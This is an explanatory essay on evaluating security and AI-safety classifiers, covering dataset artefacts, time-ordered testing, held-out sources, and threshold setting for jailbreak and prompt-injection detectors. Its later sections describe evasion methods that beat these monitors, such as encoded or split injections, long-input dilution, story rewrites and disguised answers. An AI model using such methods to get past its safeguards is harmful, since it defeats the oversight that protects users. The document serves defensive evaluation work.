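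For *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, Mahoney and Chan (2003) wrote a detector that, in their words, "could not possibly work". It checks a single byte of each packet that opens a connection and raises an alarm at any value that did not occur in training. When it checked the third byte of the sender's address, it found 79 of 177 attacks (45%) with 43 false alarms. The top four systems in the official evaluation had found between 40% and 55% of the attacks they were designed to catch.

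To see why it worked, Mahoney and Chan compared the simulation with traffic to their own department's server.

| Feature | Simulated traffic | Real traffic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different addresses opening connections | 29 | 24,924 |
| Different values of a field called window size | 7 | 523 |
| Different browsers and other web clients | 5 | 807 |
| Different versions of a remote-login program | 1 | 32 |

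The real sample's larger size doesn't explain gaps this big. Half of the addresses in the simulation appeared in the first 0.1% of the traffic, while 53% of those in the real traffic appeared only in the second half. An unfamiliar address was therefore a reliable sign of attack on the simulated network but was common on the real one.

Other clues had even less to do with attacking. Packets carry a counter, called time to live, that goes down by one at each router. In many attacks it was one lower than in harmless traffic, probably because the team had generated the two on different machines. Two attacks on mail servers were the only mail connections that skipped the usual opening greeting. An attacker could add the greeting without changing anything else, and some harmless mail programs on the real network skipped it too. In *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data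 with NetADHICT*, Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues (2009) easily recovered many of these artefacts with a general tool for exploring traffic, and found that the traffic varied extremely over time.

### The same detectors with real traffic added

Mahoney and Chan then mixed real traffic into the simulation, hour for hour, and changed the timestamps so that everything seemed to happen on one network. They left the staged attacks unchanged, but the one-byte detector that had found 79 of them now found none.

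They did the same with more serious anomaly detectors, including four of their own. They counted a detection as legitimate if the feature that revealed the attack was plausibly connected to it. For example, an odd sender address is a legitimate clue when the attack works by forging addresses, but not when it targets a public website that anyone may visit. The table shows how many of the 177 attacks each detector found at 100 false alarms.

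| Detector | Found, simulated traffic | Of which legitimate | Found, mixed traffic | Of which legitimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PHAD | 51 | 31 | 23 | 19 |
| ALAD | 47 | 16 | 12 | 10 |
| LERAD | 87 | 49 | 30 | 25 |
| NETAD | 128 | 61 | 41 | 27 |

NETAD's detection rate fell from 72% of the attacks to 23%. Most of the detections without a plausible reason disappeared, but each detector also lost about 40% to 55% of its legitimate detections. Real traffic is unusual enough that the detectors reach the limit of 100 false alarms much sooner.

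Mahoney and Chan also added real traffic to the training data, so this isn't a clean test of moving a detector to a new network. A detector trained only on the simulation would probably have done worse, since nearly every address on the real network would have been new to it. But mixing roughly doubled the traffic while the limit stayed at 100 false alarms, which made the second test stricter. The real traffic also came from a single server, and deciding which detections were legitimate took some judgement. None of this seems enough to explain losses of more than half.

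### CICIDS2017

The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity built CICIDS2017 with the earlier criticisms in mind. The attackers and victims were on separate networks with a variety of devices and operating systems. Programs trained on the behaviour of real people produced the harmless traffic, and the institute took its list of attacks from a 2016 industry report on the most common ones. The dataset contains about 2.8 million flows, each summarising one network connection and labelled as harmless or as one of 14 types of attack.

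In 2021 Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, went through the raw recordings and the source code and found mistakes at almost every stage:

- **Splitting traffic into flows.** Each side of a connection sends a closing signal when it has finished. The institute's program treated the first signal as the end of the connection and recorded the last couple of packets as a new flow. These leftovers, which carry no useful information, made up 25.9% of the data and inherited the label of the original connection.
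- **Labelling.** The institute labelled a flow as an attack if it ran between an attacker and a victim during the scheduled time. Nobody checked that anything malicious had happened in it. In two out of three botnet connections, the infected machine had tried to reach its controller and been refused.
- **Running the attacks.** A tool called DoS Hulk should tie up a web server by keeping connections open. The version used here asked the server to close them, which made it ineffective. About 41% of all the flows labelled as attacks came from this tool.

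Engelen and colleagues corrected the flows, relabelled attack connections in which the attacker sent no data, and trained one random forest on the original data and another on the corrected data.

| Class | Flows, original | Flows, corrected | F1, original | F1, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Botnet | 1,956 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Guessing passwords on a website | 1,507 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
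| Injecting scripts into a website | 652 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| Weighted average of all classes | | | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The average did not change because these classes are tiny. The classifier missed more than half of the botnet class, but that class was only 0.07% of the original data, so the misses had no visible effect on the overall score. Researchers had been taking that overall score of 0.99 as confirmation that the data were sound.

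On the original data, the classifier had learnt to recognise botnets by a packet that signals a refused connection, so it was detecting failed connections. After the correction, the absence of that packet became an important sign of botnet traffic, which may be another shortcut. The corrected score of 0.99 also comes from a random split of data from one staged network, and the relabelling removed the most confusing examples from the attack classes. The score is good evidence that the labels now match the traffic, but little evidence of how well the classifier would detect botnets on other networks.

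The institute's next data set, from 2018, contained the same leftover flows. Liu, Engelen and colleagues reviewed both data sets in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (2022) and attributed errors of this kind to the large amount of labour that such data sets require.

### Training on the future

Even accurate data can give a misleading score if the test ignores time. Most researchers shuffle their examples and hold some out at random for testing. When the attacks span several years, the classifier trains on some examples that are newer than the ones it is tested on. Malware makes the problem worse because it comes in families of closely related samples. A random split usually puts at least one member of every family into the training set, but in real use new families keep appearing.

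Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured the effect on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. They set three conditions for a fair test:

1. Every training example must be older than every test example.
2. Within each test period, the malware and the harmless apps must come from the same dates. Otherwise a classifier can separate them by age, for instance by noticing functions that Android introduced later.
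3. The share of malware in the test must match the share in real use, which they put at about 10% after finding estimates from 6% to 18.8%.

They applied these conditions to two well-known detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid. For the time-ordered tests, they trained the detectors on data from 2014 and tested them on data from the next two years. The table gives F1 scores, with the same share of malware in training and testing.

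| Test | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random split, 90% malware | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Random split, 10% malware | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Time-ordered, 90% malware | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Time-ordered, 10% malware | 0.58 | 0.32 |

The original DREBIN experiments resembled the second row, and MaMaDroid's best published result came from a setting like the first row. Under realistic conditions, DREBIN's score therefore fell from 0.91 to 0.58 and MaMaDroid's from 0.97 to 0.32.

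In the third row, 90% of the apps are malware, so a program that flags everything has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.95. DREBIN did no better than that and MaMaDroid barely did, so their high scores are not evidence that they aged well. At 10% malware, flagging everything scores only 0.18. Because the unrealistic share of malware hid nearly all the decay, correcting the dates alone would have revealed very little.

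Pendlebury and colleagues also proposed a way to summarise decay in one number. If *f*ₖ is the score in the *k*th of *N* months, the area under time is

AUT = 1/(*N* − 1) × Σₖ (*f*ₖ + *f*ₖ₊₁)/2, with *k* running from 1 to *N* − 1

AUT (area under time) is close to the average monthly score, so a good first month does little to raise the AUT of a detector that then collapses. Over 24 months, DREBIN had an AUT of 0.58, MaMaDroid 0.32, and a neural network using DREBIN's features 0.64. The published scores would have put MaMaDroid first. DREBIN beat the neural network for the first few months, so the better choice depends on how often the operator can retrain.

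A well-run malware detector would not go two years without retraining, so these figures overstate how much its performance would decay. But the extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that classifiers may not perform consistently over time even with retraining. The first study also made the task easier by leaving out apps that only one to three antivirus programs had flagged. These made up about 13% of the collection it drew on and are probably the hardest to classify.

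### Is detecting new attacks a different task?

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) that results like these have a deeper cause. Machine learning had done very well at filtering spam and recommending products, yet operators of real networks hardly used it to find intrusions. Their explanation was that machine learning is good at finding things similar to what it has seen. A spam filter learns from plenty of examples of both spam and ordinary mail, whereas a system meant to find new attacks has examples only of normal traffic and must decide what doesn't belong.

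That would work if the training data covered everything normal, which is the closed world of the title. Network traffic is too varied for this. In the real traffic from Mahoney and Chan's comparison, more than half of the addresses first appeared in the second half of the recording, and nearly all of them were presumably harmless. Sommer and Paxson added that mistakes have serious consequences, that good public test data barely exist, and that operators can't tell from an alarm about unusual traffic whether it is dangerous. They advised builders to aim at a narrow, well-understood threat.

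This argument applies only in part when a builder generates attacks from written rules. The classifier then has examples of both classes for the kinds of attack the rules cover, so the task is ordinary classification. The original problem remains for any kind of attack the rules leave out. The 1998 evaluation found the same split between familiar and new types of attack.

A new attack can't be new in every respect, because the attacker still has to achieve something. A port scan, for example, has to contact many ports, however it is disguised. Michel, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis*, build on this idea by selecting, before training any detector, features that stay stable as traffic changes. Their stability score combines how much a feature changes from one period to the next with how far it has moved from where it started.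 Without the second part, a feature that drifted slowly in one direction would look stable.

The candidate features include measures of who connects to whom, which an attacker can't easily fake while still scanning or flooding a network. In one scenario using UGR16, a network traffic dataset, detectors were scored on how well detection holds up over time. By the last test period, those using the stable features scored 0.60, compared with 0.38 for those using ordinary traffic features. One group of connection measures scored 0.52 without the selection step, so much of the gain came from describing the traffic differently and the rest from choosing stable features.

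This is encouraging, but Michel and colleagues considered only attacks that create new connections. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password may not create any. The reply therefore works best when the harm has an effect that the classifier can measure. For a language model, the closest equivalent is probably the model's answer. Disguises change the answer less than the question, although code words such as "food flavorings" can hide the harm there too.

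### Checks for generated text

Builders tend to read their synthetic attacks closely and their harmless examples hardly at all. The DARPA data are a reason to give the harmless class at least as much attention. Builders can count how many new spellings, languages, formats and message lengths appear as a sample grows, both in the generated text and in real traffic. If the count levels off in the generated text but keeps rising in real traffic, the false positive rate measured on the generated text will be too low. Builders should also read a sample of each attack class and report recall for each class separately, since an average can hide a class that is mostly mislabelled.

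A builder can easily adapt Mahoney and Chan's one-byte detector to text by training very small classifiers on features that shouldn't reveal harm, such as message length, the first word or the number of line breaks. If one catches a large share of the synthetic attacks with few false alarms, the generator has left a trace in them that the full classifier can learn too.

Their remedy needs more care with a harm classifier. Adding real traffic helped because their detectors learnt only from supposedly harmless traffic, so the extra variety widened the range they treated as normal. A harm classifier learns from both classes, so adding real text only to the harmless one could train it to recognise synthetic text instead of harm, as may have happened to Deshpande and colleagues' detectors. The builder should include real text in both classes wherever it exists.

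A test set from the same generator as the training data will contain the same traces of that generator, so at least one test should use attacks from a different source, such as another team's red teaming. Researchers have begun to do this for prompt classifiers by holding out one whole data set at a time. Jailbreaks change over time, as malware does, so another test should combine attacks from a later period with harmless messages from the same dates.

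Generated data add a complication that Pendlebury and colleagues didn't have to consider. Suppose a builder trains a classifier on generated attacks and tests it on jailbreaks published in early 2026. If the language model that generated the attacks was trained on text from later that year, its training data may have included those jailbreaks, and it may have produced close variants of them. The classifier would then be training on variants of the test attacks, even though the split looked time-ordered. To avoid this, the test attacks have to be newer than both the generator's training data and the classifier's.

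## Testing a classifier for blind spots

A builder can look for a classifier's blind spots in this order:

1. Train a model to tell the synthetic attacks from real ones, and find out what it relies on.
2. Hold out whole sources of data and whole families of attack, and test on those.
3. Test on every real attack available.
4. Report recall separately for each family of attack, at a false positive rate that the operator could tolerate.

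### Telling synthetic attacks from real ones

The first step is to test whether a classifier can tell real attacks from synthetic ones. The builder takes equal numbers of each, labels them by origin, shuffles them, trains a classifier on one part and measures its accuracy on the rest. Boudegzdame and colleagues ran this test on oversampled patient records, and *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) works out its statistics.

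If the two samples are alike, the classifier can only guess, so its accuracy on *n* test examples will average 50%, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√*n*). For 100 test examples that is 5 percentage points, and the classifier would get 59 or more right by luck less than 5% of the time. With few real attacks, the test detects only large differences. If the classifier's true accuracy is 60%, Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula implies that a test on 100 examples would fail to detect the difference more than a third of the time, and a test on 20 examples nearly four times in five.

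The classifier's accuracy matters less than what it relies on. To find out, the builder can read the examples it classified most confidently or, with a simple model, check which words or features have the most weight. If every synthetic attack is three sentences long, or none contains a spelling mistake, the builder can fix the generator.

Some differences between synthetic and real attacks don't hurt the harm classifier. If the same language model wrote both the attacks and the harmless examples, for instance, both classes share its style, so the classifier can't use style to separate them. The builder should therefore repeat the test on harmless examples and worry most about differences that appear only among the attacks. An accuracy near 50% doesn't rule out blind spots, because the test includes only real attacks that somebody noticed. Synthetic attacks can match those perfectly and still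 leave out every other kind.

The size of the difference between synthetic and real data may also predict how useful the synthetic data will be. Paxton, Akagić and colleagues (2026), in *Data Safety*, compared two sets of 60,000 synthetic images covering the same ten classes of animals and vehicles, using pre-trained image models to measure how far each set was from real photographs. Classifiers trained on the closer set did nearly as well as those trained on real photographs. Classifiers trained on the more distant set did worse, and frogs, the class with the largest gap, were among the images they most often got wrong. Only two of the three image models consistently ranked the sets this way, so a builder should use more than one.

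### Checking whether the synthetic examples are too easy

Zhang, Hussing and colleagues (2026) found in *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* that synthetic medical images can look realistic and still be too easy for a classifier to learn much from. They wanted to train classifiers to recognise five kinds of trauma, such as severe bleeding, for robots that triage casualties after a disaster. They had 362 photographs of actors and manikins made up to look injured, and used seven image-generation methods to expand the training set to 2,000 images per class. None of the methods consistently beat AugMix, a standard technique that only distorts existing photographs.

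To find out why, they took about 50 of the best images from each of five generation methods and tested them on classifiers trained on real photographs and distorted copies of those photographs. Recall was between 11% and 45% higher on the synthetic images than on matching real ones. The generators had mostly produced clean, well-lit textbook examples of injuries, while the real photographs had dirt, shadows and awkward angles. The synthetic images were therefore of a kind the classifiers already recognized reliably, and they added little near the decision boundary, where the classifiers made their mistakes.

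A second experiment, on photographs of good and defective welds, had a similar result. Starting from 500 real images per class, AugMix gave an average recall of 80.5%, while five generation methods gave between 75.4% and 77.8%. The trauma results are noisier because each test set contained only about 30% of the subjects. Zhang and colleagues also did not fully tune each generator. When they added only the hand-picked images to the real ones, recall rose for some kinds of injury and fell for others.

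A builder can run the same check on attacks by training a classifier on real ones, then comparing its recall on synthetic attacks with its recall on held-out real ones. If recall is higher on the synthetic attacks, generating more of them will probably help little. Easy examples may be even less useful here than in medicine, because attackers deliberately look for hard cases.

The comparison requires enough real attacks to train a classifier. A synthetic attack can also be hard to classify because it is flawed, for example because it is no longer harmful, so the builder still has to check the labels. Most of the image generators learned from the same few photographs as the classifiers, whereas a language model following written rules can produce a family of attacks that nobody has collected. The result is therefore stronger evidence against interpolation than against generating from rules.

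### Holding out whole sources

Researchers often test prompt classifiers by pooling several data sets, shuffling them and holding out some examples from each. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much this method overstates a classifier's performance. It pooled 18 public data sets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The attacks included direct harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that an AI system reads, such as an email. The main classifier was an activation probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's internal states as input instead of text. The language model was Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta.

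Fomin first used five-fold cross-validation, which shuffles all the prompts into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.996. Fomin then held out each data set in turn, training on the others and testing on the one held out. The AUC over all the held-out prompts was 0.912. A random harmless prompt therefore outranked a random attack 8.8% of the time, 22 times as often as in five-fold cross-validation. Three other language models had AUCs of at least 0.998 in five-fold cross-validation and between 0.829 and 0.920 with a data set held out.

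Six of the data sets contained only attacks. The table gives the probe's recall on each after training on the others.

| Held-out data set | Kind of attack | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| InjecAgent | Instructions planted in the output of an agent's tools | 98.9% |
| AdvBench | Direct harmful requests | 90.8% |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 79.4% |
| LLMail | Instructions planted in emails | 71.4% |
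| Yanismiraoui | Jailbreaks in several languages | 55.8% |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests, some with added context | 42.8% |

AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, yet recall was more than twice as high on one as on the other. The results also depended on the language model, so a builder can't assume that a result from one model will hold for another. A probe on the much smaller Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of the InjecAgent attacks.

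Overlap between data sets raises even these figures. When Fomin held out AdvBench and HarmBench together, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, because training on one had helped the probe classify the other. Exact copies of prompts that appeared in more than one data set also made up 10.5% of the collection. All of these were harmless prompts, so a builder should remove duplicates before holding anything out.

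With synthetic data, the examples that one generator produces from one set of instructions are the closest equivalent to a separate data set. A builder can leave everything that one language model wrote, or everything that came from one set of prompts, out of training and check whether recall drops on those examples.

### Shortcuts and the fixes that failed

Besides the six data sets that contained only attacks, five contained only harmless prompts. Any feature that identifies one of these 11 data sets also reveals the label. For example, a probe might learn that text formatted like the Enron company's emails is harmless. Features that could serve as shortcuts were present in the prompts. Fomin trained a separate classifier to name the data set a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. But the 11 data sets don't explain the whole gap, which was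 still 12.5 percentage points on five data sets with a reasonable mix of both classes.

To find individual shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. People can often tell what such a feature responds to. For each feature, Fomin calculated its retention:

*r* = the smallest value, over all data sets *i*, of *w*₋ᵢ / *w*

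Here *w* is the feature's weight in a classifier trained on all the data sets, and *w*₋ᵢ is its weight in one trained without data set *i*. A feature whose weight falls from 2 to 0.5 when one data set is left out has a retention of 0.25.

Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts for Llama and 22 for the larger Gemma-3-27B. These counts depend heavily on the cutoff. For Llama, the share of shortcuts ranges from 14% at a cutoff of 0.3 to 56% at 0.7. Eight of Llama's 14 shortcuts were about as common in harmless prompts as in attacks. The other six looked like good signs of an attack in the pooled data, and only leaving out a data set revealed that they were shortcuts.

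Fomin then tried seven ways of closing the gap, six on Llama and one on Gemma.

| Attempted fix | Change in held-out score, percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Delete the shortcut features (Gemma) | +0.7 |
| Train against an opponent that tries to identify the data set | +0.4 |
| Balance attacks and harmless prompts | 0.0 |
| Give large data sets somewhat less weight | −0.5 |
| Balance the kinds of attack | −0.8 |
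| Give every data set equal weight | −1.0 |
| Remove the 16 directions that best identify the data set | −1.75 |

When the directions that identified data sets were removed from the activations, recall rose by 21.4 points on LLMail and fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference, so the directions that identified data sets must also have carried some of the information needed to recognise attacks, which suggests why the problem is hard.

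Deleting the 14 shortcut features on Llama hardly changed the AUC, because other features carried the same information. Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Part of the gap probably comes from missing coverage, since a held-out data set may contain a kind of attack that the others lack. Collecting each kind of attack, and harmless text in the same formats, from several sources would probably help with both shortcuts and missing coverage, but Fomin didn't test this.

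### Holding out attack families

A developer whose examples all come from one generator can still test for blind spots by keeping some kinds of attack out of training. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) did this with 5,441 synthetic prompts. The classifier scored 100% on a random split, but its accuracy fell to 75.5% when Akhi left three kinds of attack out of training: instructions in an encoding such as base64, instructions split into pieces for the model to reassemble, and attacks in other languages. In a repeat of the experiment, the classifier caught every test attack of the kinds it had trained on and 88.1% of the split ones, but only 18.2% of the encoded ones. Cutting the training data to a quarter made no clear difference, so the problem was the missing kinds of attack rather than the number of examples.

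*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector that passed this kind of test. When each of four attack families was held out in turn, it had an average recall of 99.98% and no false positives. All four families try to make a model reveal its hidden instructions, and detection may well generalise better within such a narrow harm than across prompt injection as a whole. But the harmless test prompts came from the same pool as the harmless training prompts. If that pool has a distinctive style, a detector could pass by treating everything in any other style as an attack. A builder should hold out harmless sources as well.

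### Long inputs and the Gemini probes

Google DeepMind designed its held-out tests to reflect how real traffic would differ from the training data. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained activation probes to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. They set the threshold using fewer kinds of traffic than they trained on, and kept four kinds for testing only. The ordinary requests also came from different Google products in training and testing.

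The table compares three of their probes by the percentage of harmless traffic each wrongly flagged and the percentage of attacks each missed.

| Traffic | Used for | Attention probe | Windowed probe | Attention probe also trained on long inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless: ordinary short requests | Training, threshold, test | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Harmless: short security questions | Training, test | 10.1 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
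| Harmless: security conversations over several turns | Training, test | 3.3 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| Harmless: long coding requests | Test only | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Attacks: short | Training, threshold, test | 10.0 | 8.6 | 9.4 |
| Attacks: over several turns | Training, test | 35.9 | 26.3 | 29.3 |
| Attacks: long | Test only | 87.9 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| Attacks: published jailbreaks | Test only | 2.4 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
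| Attacks: rewritten as stories | Test only | 43.4 | 42.5 | 35.5 |

Kramár and colleagues made the long inputs by surrounding a short request with up to a million tokens of computer code. The attention probe, which takes a weighted average over all the tokens, missed nearly nine in ten of the long attacks. A simpler probe that averages every token equally missed 99.1%, which is unsurprising because a harmful request of 100 tokens makes up only 1/9,000 of the average over a 900,000-token input.

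Using the highest token score instead of the average avoids that problem but can make a probe more likely to flag long harmless inputs. Suppose one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold by chance. The probe would then flag 0.1% of harmless inputs with 1,000 tokens, but 59% of those with 900,000. One of the probes that Kramár and colleagues built this way flagged 82% of the long harmless requests.

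The windowed probe averages over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest of those averages, an idea from an earlier study of probes for high-stakes conversations. This reduces the influence of a single odd token, while a harmful sentence still stands out. The probe missed just 3.0% of the long attacks, although it was trained only on short inputs.

Adding long inputs to the training data fixed the same problem without the new architecture, but made training 22 times as expensive. It may also have helped with story attacks and multi-turn attacks, since the attention probe then missed somewhat fewer of both. Kramár and colleagues conclude that a probe needs both a suitable architecture and varied training data to generalise broadly. Neither was enough here, since the windowed probe still missed a quarter of the multi-turn attacks, which it had trained on, and more than two-fifths of the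 story attacks.

A builder who looked only at the study's overall error score could easily have overlooked the long attacks, because the score counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The score was 3.5% for the attention probe and 2.6% for the windowed one.

### Testing on every real attack

Real attacks are the best test, as long as the builder hasn't already used them. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) sets a good standard by keeping its outside test data out of feature design, training, model selection and threshold setting. A builder who generates synthetic data also has to keep test attacks out of the constitution and the generator's prompt, because an attack that inspired a rule or served as an example has become part of the training data.

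Classifiers often do much worse on attacks written by other people. Akhi's classifier caught 22.2% of 60 human-written injections from a public collection. Two widely used public detectors caught 36.7% and 41.7%, while one trained on other examples from the same collection caught 98.3%. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested safety classifiers from several companies on newly written prompts, and all of them did substantially worse than on public benchmarks. Nvidia's fell from 64.8% on the benchmarks to 24.1% on the new prompts.

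A good result on a small set of real attacks is less informative than a bad one. Suppose a classifier catches all of 60 real attacks. If its true miss rate is *m*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* attacks is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *m* gives

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

For 60 attacks, *m* is 4.9%, so the builder can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 5%. A single miss would raise the bound to 7.7%. To show that the miss rate is below 1%, the builder would need 299 attacks without a miss. To show that it is below 0.1%, the builder would need about 3,000.

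This bound holds only for attacks drawn independently from the same population as the 60. If the 60 are ten versions each of six tricks, and the classifier catches either every version of a trick or none, the builder has only six independent tests, and the same formula gives a bound of 39%.

An adaptive attacker violates the assumption even more. The 60 known attacks came from people who faced an earlier safeguard or none. Someone facing the new classifier keeps trying different attacks until the classifier misses one. Suppose the true miss rate is 5%, about the highest rate consistent with the test, and each attempt is independent. An attacker who makes 60 attempts has a 95% chance of getting at least one through. The attacker can then reuse and share whatever worked, and the miss rate on later attacks could be close to 100%.

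None of the tests described so far measures resistance to adaptive attackers. Fomin warns that holding out data sets doesn't test for it, and Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks. To measure it, a builder needs red teamers who can attack the finished classifier repeatedly, and should report both the recall and how long the red teamers took to break the classifier.

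### Reporting recall for each family

Suppose a classifier catches 99% of the attacks in familiar families, which make up 80% of the test set, and 30% of the rest. Its average recall is

0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.852

In this case, about 95% of the misses come from families that make up one-fifth of the attacks, and an attacker who switches to those families will succeed 70% of the time. A classifier that is fairly good at everything could have the same 85% average. The average also depends on the mix of attacks the builder happened to collect. If the weak families made up only 2% of the test set, the same classifier would average 97.6%.

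Ten varied examples of each family are enough to expose a blind spot this large. A classifier that catches 30% of a family will catch nine or more out of ten examples in only about one in 7,000 such tests. Ten examples give little information, though, about whether a miss rate is 1% or 5%.

AUC can hide a blind spot even when the builder reports it for each attack family. It is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold is lowered, which equals the average recall over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%. An operator who can tolerate a false positive rate of only 1% uses just the first hundredth of that curve, which contributes at most 0.01 to the area. If a family's attacks all score higher than 94% of harmless traffic but lower than the other 6%, its AUC is 0.94, but its recall at a false positive rate of 5% is zero.

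*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) found several similar cases. It tested four detectors that read a language model's internal signals, using four models and twelve families of published jailbreaks. The table gives some results for one detector, MTK, on Llama-2, with the threshold set for a 5% false positive rate on real users' prompts.

| Family | How the attack works | AUC | Recall |
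| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoDAN | A program evolves jailbreak templates | 0.969 | 93.6% |
| SAA | A template plus a string of characters chosen by a search program | 0.942 | 11.4% |
| PAIR | A language model rewrites the request until it works | 0.936 | 76.8% |
| Zulu | The request is in Zulu | 0.902 | 3.4% |

The detector had a slightly higher AUC on SAA attacks than on PAIR attacks, but it caught far fewer of the SAA attacks. Nearly all of them scored just below the threshold. Lowering the threshold slightly raised the false positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% and recall on SAA from 11.4% to 100%.

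At a stricter target false positive rate of 1%, none of the four detectors caught more than 41.6% of attacks on any model, averaged over the families, even though their average AUCs were as high as 0.962. The share of password-extraction attacks that Fomin's probe caught also dropped, from 54.1% at a false positive rate of 3% to 11.5% at 0.4%.

A builder can also use the results for each family to choose a second detector. Tehabsim and colleagues included a simple filter that measures how unpredictable a prompt's text is. It caught at most about a quarter of attacks on average, but on three of the four models it caught every SAA attack, because the strings of characters in those attacks look nothing like ordinary writing.

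After repairing a blind spot, the builder has to rerun the tests on every attack family. MTK compares each prompt with a reference set of 800 harmless and 800 malicious examples. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the malicious ones with examples resembling SAA and reset the threshold. On Llama-3, recall on SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average recall on the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same replacement lowered recall on SAA from 43.8% to 32.4% and average recall on the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%.

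Repairing a blind spot can also cause false alarms. Akhi added just 24 examples of encoded and split attacks to the training set, and recall on encoded attacks in new formats rose from 23.3% to 96.0%. But the training set contained no harmless encoded prompts, so the classifier learned to treat the encoding as the attack. The share of harmless encoded prompts it let through fell from 92.0% to 9.3%.

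## Setting thresholds on real traffic

Even when every attack in the training set is synthetic, a builder can set the threshold using real harmless messages, because a running service produces millions of them. The builder can take a large random sample of traffic, treat all of it as harmless, and choose the threshold that flags the target fraction. The few attacks in the sample will barely affect the threshold, as long as they are much rarer than the target flag rate.

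### How synthetic text misplaces a threshold

Suppose a builder sets the threshold so that the classifier flags 0.1% of synthetic harmless messages. Real users also paste in things that the generator never wrote, such as error logs and badly scanned manuals. If these make up 2% of real traffic and the classifier flags 5% of them, the real false positive rate is

0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 5% ≈ 0.2%

which is twice what the builder measured.

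The threshold can also end up too high. A good training set contains many hard negatives, and few real messages are as difficult. A threshold that flags 0.1% of the hard negatives might flag only 0.01% of real traffic. In that case, the builder could lower the threshold and catch more attacks while still flagging no more than 0.1% of real traffic.

A threshold tuned on real traffic from one service can give a different flag rate on another. Cunningham and colleagues tuned three versions of their safeguard to a flag rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a public collection of a million logged ChatGPT conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, the three versions flagged 0.073%, 0.038% and 0.036%. Flagging less than the target is more convenient than flagging more, but the rates differed by up to a factor of two, so a builder can't correct for the change of service with a fixed multiplier.

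### Choosing the threshold

A builder with access to real traffic can proceed as follows:

1. Fix a tolerable flag rate, based on how many refusals users will put up with or how many messages reviewers can read. At 10 million exchanges a day, a rate of 0.05% means 5,000 flags.
2. Score real traffic without acting on the flags. The builder can replay logged conversations or run the classifier alongside the live service and record what it would have blocked, which is called a shadow deployment.
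3. Sort the scores and put the threshold at the point that only the tolerable share exceeds.
4. Measure recall on the attack set at that threshold, separately for each family of attack. Compare different classifiers this way and keep the one that catches the most.

A badly chosen threshold does users no harm if the builder doesn't act on the flags. Blocking requests would also change the traffic, since people who get a refusal often rephrase and try again.

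Logs let the builder test several classifiers on the same messages, but only if the operator has kept them. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, customers who use its Fable models must by default let it keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. Some customers can opt out, and if they do, there are no logs of their traffic to replay.

The sample also has to be large. If the true flag rate is 0.05%, a sample of 10,000 messages will contain about five flags, and anything from one to ten would be unsurprising. A million messages would give about 500, with a margin of error of roughly 45.

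In theory, a builder could set the threshold from costs instead. If *F* is the cost of a false alarm, *M* the cost of a missed attack and *p* the probability that an exchange is an attack, flagging it is worthwhile when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a missed attack is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should flag anything with more than about a 0.01% chance of being an attack. But this rule requires accurate probabilities, which training on synthetic attacks tends to distort, and few people could say how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm. A flag rate is easier to measure and defend.

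### Judging the question and the answer together

Human testers found two weaknesses in the first Constitutional Classifiers, which judged the user's messages and the model's answers separately. Some testers scattered a harmful request through harmless material and had the model reassemble it, so the input classifier never received the request in one piece. Others had the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless without the question, which the output classifier didn't receive. If a disguised answer is identical to a harmless one, a classifier given only the answer can't tell them apart, however much training data is used.

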